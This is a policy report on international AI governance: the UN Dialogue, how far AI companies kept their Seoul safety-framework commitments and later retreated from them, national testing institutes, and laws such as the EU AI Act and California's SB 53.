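The published result compares governments with everyone else, not rich countries with poor ones. Developing countries are a majority of UN members, so their priorities would weigh heavily in any count of governments. Aneja and Gupta add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Many of the groups that ranked safety first are therefore probably in developing countries and disagree with their own governments.

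A country without a leading AI company has some reason to favour restraint, because limits on frontier models would not reduce its jobs or tax revenue and might protect it from harm. But it also depends on systems that it does not control. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes other countries' choice as one between proprietary American systems and Chinese models with downloadable weights. The risk of dependence became concrete in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days and foreign customers had no say.

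Restraint could also take away the tools that poorer countries find most useful. Developers in the Global South adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for tasks such as predicting crop yields and reading medical scans. The panel points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, so criminals can keep using it too. A strict safety rule might stop companies from releasing their most capable models as open weights. A hospital in Nairobi that built its software on an open model would keep its old copy but might never get a better one.

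The UN can realistically deliver training programmes, shared computing centres and development money, which are familiar work for it, but no UN meeting can make a company in California stop training a model. More than 20 states have already nominated centres for a UN-backed network on AI capacity, and Guterres plans to propose a Global Fund for AI.

Building capacity is also partly a safety measure. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the plenary that, without skills and institutions, countries cannot regulate AI effectively or help shape global rules. A regulator that cannot test a medical chatbot in the local language cannot know whether it is safe. In one case the panel cites, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

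Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, arguing that it hides who profits when a brittle and risky technology spreads. The panel's findings give them some support, since it found that access alone does not bring equal benefits. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, but the screening saved people's sight because a health service was there to treat them. A country that gets the models without the clinics or regulators would take on most of the risk and benefit little.

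### Legitimacy and the lowest common denominator

The case for the UN is that it includes more governments. Only 28 countries took part at Bletchley, and ten endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, whereas the Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members on formally equal terms. Governments have less reason to respect rules they had no part in making. But including everyone also makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of any universal process, and getting beyond the lowest common denominator as the great challenge.

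Governments' objections would shrink the text. Suppose a draft calls for common tests of frontier models, public money for computing centres in Africa, and an end to export controls on chips. The United States strikes out the tests as global governance and the end to export controls as a threat to its security. Donor governments make the funding voluntary. Only a sentence about the importance of cooperation remains, similar to the co-chairs' fourth area of convergence.

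The United Nations has universal membership, but the Assembly can act without unanimity. It appointed the panel by vote, over two objections, and could adopt a firm text on AI the same way. But such a resolution would only be a recommendation, and if the United States or China voted against it, one of the governments best placed to control the leading developers would have rejected it.

Supporters of the UN process reply that governments need common evidence before they can agree on rules. Guterres told the Dialogue that countries now have a shared base of evidence, and Ressa hopes that the report will bring them "to the same reality". The argument is fair where governments disagree about facts. Few of them can test a frontier model, so an assessment by experts from 37 countries is more useful than competing claims from companies. Governments should also find it harder to dismiss the loss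 of control over AI as science fiction when Chinese, American and Russian scientists have all signed a report that takes it seriously.

Evidence helps less when governments agree on the facts but want different things. A study can't settle who should pay for data centres in Lesotho, for example. Aneja and Gupta add that researchers and campaigners documented many of AI's harms long before the Dialogue, so the problem is a lack of action rather than evidence. The panel doesn't want governments to wait either, and Ressa urged them not to wait for certainty that would come too late. The case for gathering evidence before acting is therefore stronger for the risks of frontier models than for harms such as AI-generated images of child abuse, which are well documented and which nobody at the Dialogue defended.

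Guterres did make a specific proposal on child safety, the AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would test any system that children can reach, with independent oversight, prevent their systems from producing sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with human support. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) treats building on the pledge as a task for the next secretary-general. The pledge is precise enough for outsiders to check whether companies comply, but it is voluntary.

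Chatham House suggests that smaller coalitions work out common standards and the UN connect them, rather than everyone seeking universal agreement. Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A developer in a small country could then document a system once and submit the same file to several regulators. Chatham House accepts that this approach could not bind the United States or China, and expects it to work best among other countries. Shared terms would also make a later treaty easier to write, since the parties would already agree on what "serious incident" means.

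### New York, May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it. Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, they must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This task is more demanding than their predecessors' because states would have to agree on a joint text for the first time in this process.

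The understandings would still not be rules. Governments only have to agree on which areas matter most, and the result will serve as "an input" to a review of the Global Digital Compact and to further discussions. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly could use the review to ask for negotiations, but nothing in the resolution indicates that it will. Specialists at a Brookings meeting in July doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance soon unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models.

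The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Some participants at the Brookings meeting read its mandate as covering only one more session, while the panel's members serve until February 2029. The Assembly may decide at the review whether both bodies continue and on what terms. Guterres, who pushed for them, will have left office by then. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House sees a risk that it will become a lower priority for the UN.

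## Were the summit promises kept?

The summit promises were only partly kept. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, but most of the frameworks are vague about when the company would stop, and several companies have since weakened theirs. Governments never produced the common risk thresholds that their ministers had planned at Seoul.

### Who published a framework

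The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks who did. The March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published about a month after the deadline, lists twelve frameworks. Two were provisional, as OpenAI called its framework a beta and xAI called its own a draft.

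Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later, so the twelve make up 60% of the signatories. METR's December edition lists the same twelve. Signatories that missed the deadline evidently felt little pressure to catch up.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It treats two others as special cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices.

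The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, graded nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published one either, but they did not break the Seoul commitments because they never signed them.

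### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul companies also promised that their frameworks would cover certain things. METR's December count shows how many of the twelve have a passage on each:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

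METR recorded whether a passage exists, however weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, graded the wording of the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took their 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

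These percentages measure companies against a standard borrowed from nuclear power, so a company could keep every promise it made in the Seoul text and still score badly. A fairer benchmark is what companies have already shown to be possible. A framework that combined the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

No framework scored above 50% for its promise to stop when safeguards fall short. OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest capability level, but its framework does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide which risks meet that standard.

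Outside review is rarer still. Only G42 and Anthropic commit to an outside check roughly every year, and Anthropic's covers whether the company followed its procedures, leaving aside whether the safeguards work. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses.)

### One pledge in four companies

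The pledge to set thresholds for intolerable risk shows how this worked in practice. Under the Seoul text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The table compares an earlier and a later version of four companies' frameworks, using descriptions from METR, Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute, and Williams and Freund's commentary on Anthropic.

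| Company | Earlier threshold | Later revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | February 2026: keeps chemical and biological weapons, drops radiological and nuclear ones, adds sabotage by AI | Mixed coverage; weaker on automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and other weapons: names specific capabilities, such as help with a self-replicating agent | Version 3.0: refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" | Less precise, though it covers more kinds of risk |
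| Meta | Critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | April 2026: in some cases a substantial contribution is enough; adds loss of control | Broader, but with no published test scores for biological risk |
| xAI | February 2025 draft: specific capability thresholds | August 2025: removes them, but has numerical limits for biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks | Weaker |

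All four companies formally kept the pledge by publishing what they call thresholds, but an outsider may not be able to tell when a model has crossed one. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If a Google model doubled the pace of research, a critic could have cited the old text against the company, but under the new text the two sides would first have to agree on which years count and how much acceleration is substantial.

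Anthropic's revision raised the threshold for automated research. Under its earlier policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single threshold, for a model that can produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. A model that could replace entry-level researchers without speeding up progress that much would have triggered the old duty but not the new one.

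The timing of xAI's change looks worst. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the February draft. The final framework, published in August, dropped those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from xAI, though companies may have good reasons to revise a draft.

None of the twelve frameworks states how likely a severe harm would have to be for the company to consider the risk intolerable. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, or how bad the result could be. Because the frameworks give no probability, each company's leadership decides what counts as intolerable when the test results arrive.

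### Retreats from the promise to stop

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. In the framework, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

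In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund set out the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. First, the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful rivals could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

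Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some stronger ones, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months that includes its reasons for going ahead with development and release. It will also try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

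Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent protection. But they acknowledge that a pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would attract far less attention. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

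The argument from competition is serious, but the Seoul commitments make no exception for competition. Anthropic remains a signatory, and it promised in Seoul to stop if no safeguard is enough. A framework without a commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of rivals' models.

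Such clauses can lead companies to lower their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose one company releases a model with weak protection against misuse. A second company finds that its own model would add little to the existing danger, and relaxes its safeguards. A third then judges its own model against both. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but the total risk rises. Stelling and colleagues report a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

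xAI's final framework retreated in smaller steps. The February draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, and the August version does not. Where the draft had "would", the final text mostly has "may".

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic made the biggest retreat but met this condition better than xAI or Google DeepMind. It published a long account of its reasoning, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the other two companies' changes.

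Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version has early-warning levels below its main thresholds, and the framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and models used inside the company. Legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching at the time, so the Seoul pledge may have contributed little to these changes.

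### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Publishing a framework is one thing and following it is another. The best-documented dispute about a company's conduct concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a dossier from a campaign group, gives the sequence of events:

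- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the company had not published a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, because the release was "experimental".
- On 9 April, Google told a reporter that it had tested the model internally before release. It did not answer direct questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it.
- On 16 April, Google published a model card that did not mention outside testing.
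- On 28 April, it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, according to Fortune (2025). In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments (published by PauseAI UK, 2025). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and name the outside testers.

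Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said the British institute and other outside testers check the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5. However, the company confirmed to TIME that it had not given the British institute access before the release.

Google's position is better on the first of the two relevant points in the Seoul commitments than on the second. The first requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it did its own tests before deployment, and nobody has shown otherwise. Even PauseAI alleges only that the company broke the spirit of this point.

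The eighth point requires companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer reporters' questions about this in April, and it confirmed the British institute's role only after the letter, five months after the release. The parliamentarians have the stronger case here. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for the explanation, so Google can argue that it was late but did not break the commitment.

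Nolan describes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. The argument is plausible, but it shows that a company can take a model outside the commitments by how it classifies it. The clearest mismatch between words and conduct is at xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though its own framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

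Some evidence also suggests that frameworks change what companies do. Anthropic has put in place the stronger protections that its policy required for models that might help people build biological weapons, and the employee who led the policy's 2026 revision has described how much work they took. It is less clear how to count Anthropic's 2026 decision to restrict its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. The decision was a real act of restraint, but the formal threshold for cyberattacks was in a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, not in its main policy.

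### The White House pledges

The Seoul commitments had a forerunner in the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on the models' limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company got a yes on 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had the least time to comply, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%.

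Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them do not make such models and earned the points automatically. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven at zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be correct. The other five companies each got at most two thirds of the points, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

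A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have acted. A company may reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its models, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required it to publish anything. A high score doesn't prove that the pledge worked, because the company might have done the same without it. The six best performers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may already have been the companies investing most in safety.

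### The thresholds that governments never set

Government ministers at the Seoul summit had also hoped to draw up proposals on severe risks, including common thresholds, before the French summit.

The Paris summit did not follow up on the Seoul promises. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says the summit was supposed to build on them but "ignored them entirely". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, says the sessions on companies' safety frameworks took place away from the summit, in hotels that the participating organisations had booked in a hurry. Both pieces are by critics of the summit, but its official statement supports their account. The RUSI commentary also cites a newspaper report that the United States had insisted that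 the statement leave out existential risk. If that is right, the United States had backed the work at Seoul and then, nine months later and under a new president, helped to sideline it.

The New Delhi summit's declaration contains no common thresholds either. Governments did worse than the companies on this measure, since 60% of the companies published a framework and the governments published no joint threshold. However, the ministers had made a weaker commitment than the companies, because they had only "set the ambition" of making proposals.

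Companies therefore still decide for themselves how much harm is severe, and their definitions differ widely. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's covers malicious use that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without a figure. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would be well above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's.

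### Why nobody can settle the score

Three groups of researchers have graded many of the same companies. The table shows their results for companies that have published a framework and that at least two of the groups graded.

| Company | Wording of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 80% |
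| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | D | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 43% |

All three assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, which is some reason to trust the ranking. The scores themselves are less reliable because they depend on the method. Microsoft got 18% when researchers compared its framework with nuclear safety practice, and 73% when they looked for public signs that it had kept some loosely worded promises.

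Much of the difficulty in judging whether companies kept their promises comes from the wording. One White House commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues had to define that themselves, and chose to check whether a company names such a team and gives it enough resources or authority. Two researchers scored each company separately, and even with written criteria they disagreed on about a quarter of their first answers. The researchers gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

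The evidence also comes mostly from the companies being judged. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as published and substantially implemented, but the finding on implementation is based on the company's own answer to a survey. xAI, which had answered the institute's earlier surveys, did not answer this one. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues have the same problem. A company's score will be wrong if its practices are better or worse than its documents indicate, and only an independent audit could detect this.

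Even a well-informed government may prefer not to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. In July 2025 a member of the British parliament asked ministers for their assessment of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its own institute was in regular contact with the company. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She did not say whether Google had complied, and the Seoul commitments did not require anyone to decide.

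## Did the promises lead to institutions and laws?

The summit promises may have mattered as a first step, even though no one had to judge whether companies and governments kept them. The summits clearly helped governments create testing institutes, a network connecting them and a shared scientific report. By 2026 California required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and EU law required something similar, but the summits' contribution to these laws is harder to establish.

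*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written just before the Paris meeting, argues that regular summits turned talk into commitments because governments at Seoul could ask companies to bring their frameworks to the next one. It also credits the series with strengthening safety teams inside companies and giving the EU's Code of Practice something to build on. The memo mostly asserts these effects without testing them, and its authors, who include two Google DeepMind employees and Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the scientific report, were not detached observers.

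### Testing institutes that depend on goodwill

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in mid-2023, some months before the Bletchley summit, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its work on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech.

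The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American institute and its British counterpart have both outlasted the governments that founded them.

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it relies on developers' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly say that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute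 and the company disagree about a model's safety. If the institute found that a model could break into hospital networks and the developer replied that its safeguards were good enough, the institute could argue and inform ministers, but the developer could still release the model.

Access seems to have improved. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, another committee of MPs was worried by reports that developers were not letting the institute test models before release. By July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to recent frontier models, including Google DeepMind's, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

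The American institute also works by agreement. It made its first deals with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and these continue under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such memoranda usually create no legal duty. In May 2026 the institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

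But the institute is fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

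Its place in American policy is uncertain too. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role. The administration finalised the voluntary framework for this access in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check what companies have agreed to or whether they are complying.

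### The network and its changing name

The network of institutes has the clearest link to a summit. Its members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and their mission statement describes the group as "affirming and building on" a statement of intent from the Seoul summit (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but is not a member of the network.

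Members have tested models together. Before the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a joint method on Meta's Llama 3.1, and later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. Joint exercises matter because results depend heavily on method. One institute might give a model a single attempt at a hacking task and record a failure, while another allows twenty attempts and records a success. Both results would be correct, but a minister comparing them could draw the wrong conclusion about which country had the safer model.

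In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American institute and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names within ten months, though the Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept it.

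The network's new name describes its work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first joint guidance, written mainly for independent testers. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings comparable, and bring out a model's full capabilities, as well as what to log. Common methods would make compliance with a later treaty easier to verify. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not specify what result should stop a release.

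### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Two brief updates appeared between the two full editions. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but it makes no policy recommendations.

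Its readers are mainly officials and researchers preparing for meetings like these. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 saw the forums converging on a common list of risks, partly because of this report and the UN panel's. That is the considered impression of specialists, and it is hard to separate the two reports' influence because Bengio leads both efforts. A shared description of the risks has not led to agreement on limits. The New Delhi declaration avoided the word "risk" two weeks after the report's second edition appeared.

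### From a pledge to a legal duty

The laws that most resemble the Seoul commitments are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models. A Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. Meta refused to sign the code, which is voluntary, but must still comply with the act.

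The Seoul promise to set risk thresholds shows what changed on the way into law:

| Text | What it requires on thresholds | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, point 2 | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated | None | Frameworks due February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, define which risks are acceptable and proceed only if the model's risks are | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
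| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that explains the thresholds for catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

Models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU agreed this year to delay part of the AI Act by 16 months, but the delay applies to high-risk uses such as software for screening job applicants.

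The California law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose a large developer's framework says it will not release a model that could help an amateur make a virus until certain filters are in place, and the developer then releases one without them. California's attorney general can sue the developer, whereas under the Seoul text critics could only complain.

But the company still writes the framework, so it could loosen the threshold and then release the model, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI's removal of its capability thresholds in August 2025, for which researchers found no clear explanation, would now require a published justification but would not necessarily be illegal. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents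 and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework.

The EU has gone further. Companies there also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it. The Seoul commitments lacked this outside oversight. The code also keeps the substance of the most demanding Seoul promise, to stop when no safeguard is enough. The American laws contain no such rule, so a company must stop only if its own framework says that it will.

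The public may learn less from the European system than from the Californian one. Signatories of the code must send their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to reduce the risks.

### What the summits caused

Work on the EU and California laws began before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not produce them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted rules for general-purpose models. EU governments gave the act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their commitments in Seoul. In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and the bill already required a written safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener later introduced SB 53.

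Safety frameworks also predate the Seoul pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before the summit opened, though Google DeepMind did so only a few days before. The other nine of the twelve frameworks came later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, around the Paris deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge. Some of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually, but the summits made them do it publicly and by a particular date.

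The bunching suggests a less direct influence on the law. Legislators could easily dismiss a practice of three companies as a peculiarity of firms that worry about catastrophe, but they could treat it as normal once a dozen had adopted it, including several of the world's largest companies. SB 53's opening findings, for example, describe published frameworks as an existing industry best practice and add that voluntary reporting has not been consistent enough to protect the public. This is good evidence that voluntary frameworks helped shape the law, but weaker evidence that the summits did, because the findings don't mention the Seoul summit and the practice had begun without it.

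The evidence linking the European code to the summits has a similar gap. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organises the drafting, which started a few months after the Seoul summit. The experts drafting the code knew about the summit commitments, but they also had Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and the act's own list of duties to draw on. Velasco and colleagues don't identify a particular clause that came from a summit.

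Better evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced later rules would be a drafting note that cites them as the source of a rule, or an interview in which a drafter explains what the code would have said without them. Researchers could also look for a rule that appears in the Seoul commitments and then in a law, but not in any earlier bill or company policy. Capability thresholds don't qualify, because Anthropic's 2023 policy already included them.

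The AI safety institutes were only partly a result of the summits. Britain's taskforce existed before Bletchley, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety testing two days before the summit began. Bletchley probably brought the announcements forward and gave other countries a model to copy. The network of institutes and the scientific report are the only results that are hard to imagine without the summits.

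### Could the pledges have delayed the law?

Voluntary promises may also hinder binding ones. A minister with signatures from sixteen companies can tell parliament that the companies are already dealing with the problem, and legislators with many other priorities may welcome that assurance.

In the American accord of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on voluntary steps, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord says that "over time, it may make sense" to write the steps into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the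 accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, stood beside the executives that day and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The timing doesn't support the charge, though. That same morning, before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a bill were already stuck. Senators had been arguing for weeks over how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). The accord did not stop the talks, though it may have made it easier to leave them stalled.

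In early 2024 Britain's Conservative government set out the conditions under which it would legislate on AI, an approach the law firm Gilbert + Tobin likened to a policy of "mañana". One condition was that ministers were no longer confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures. Under that test, any pledge that appeared to be working gave ministers a reason to delay legislation.

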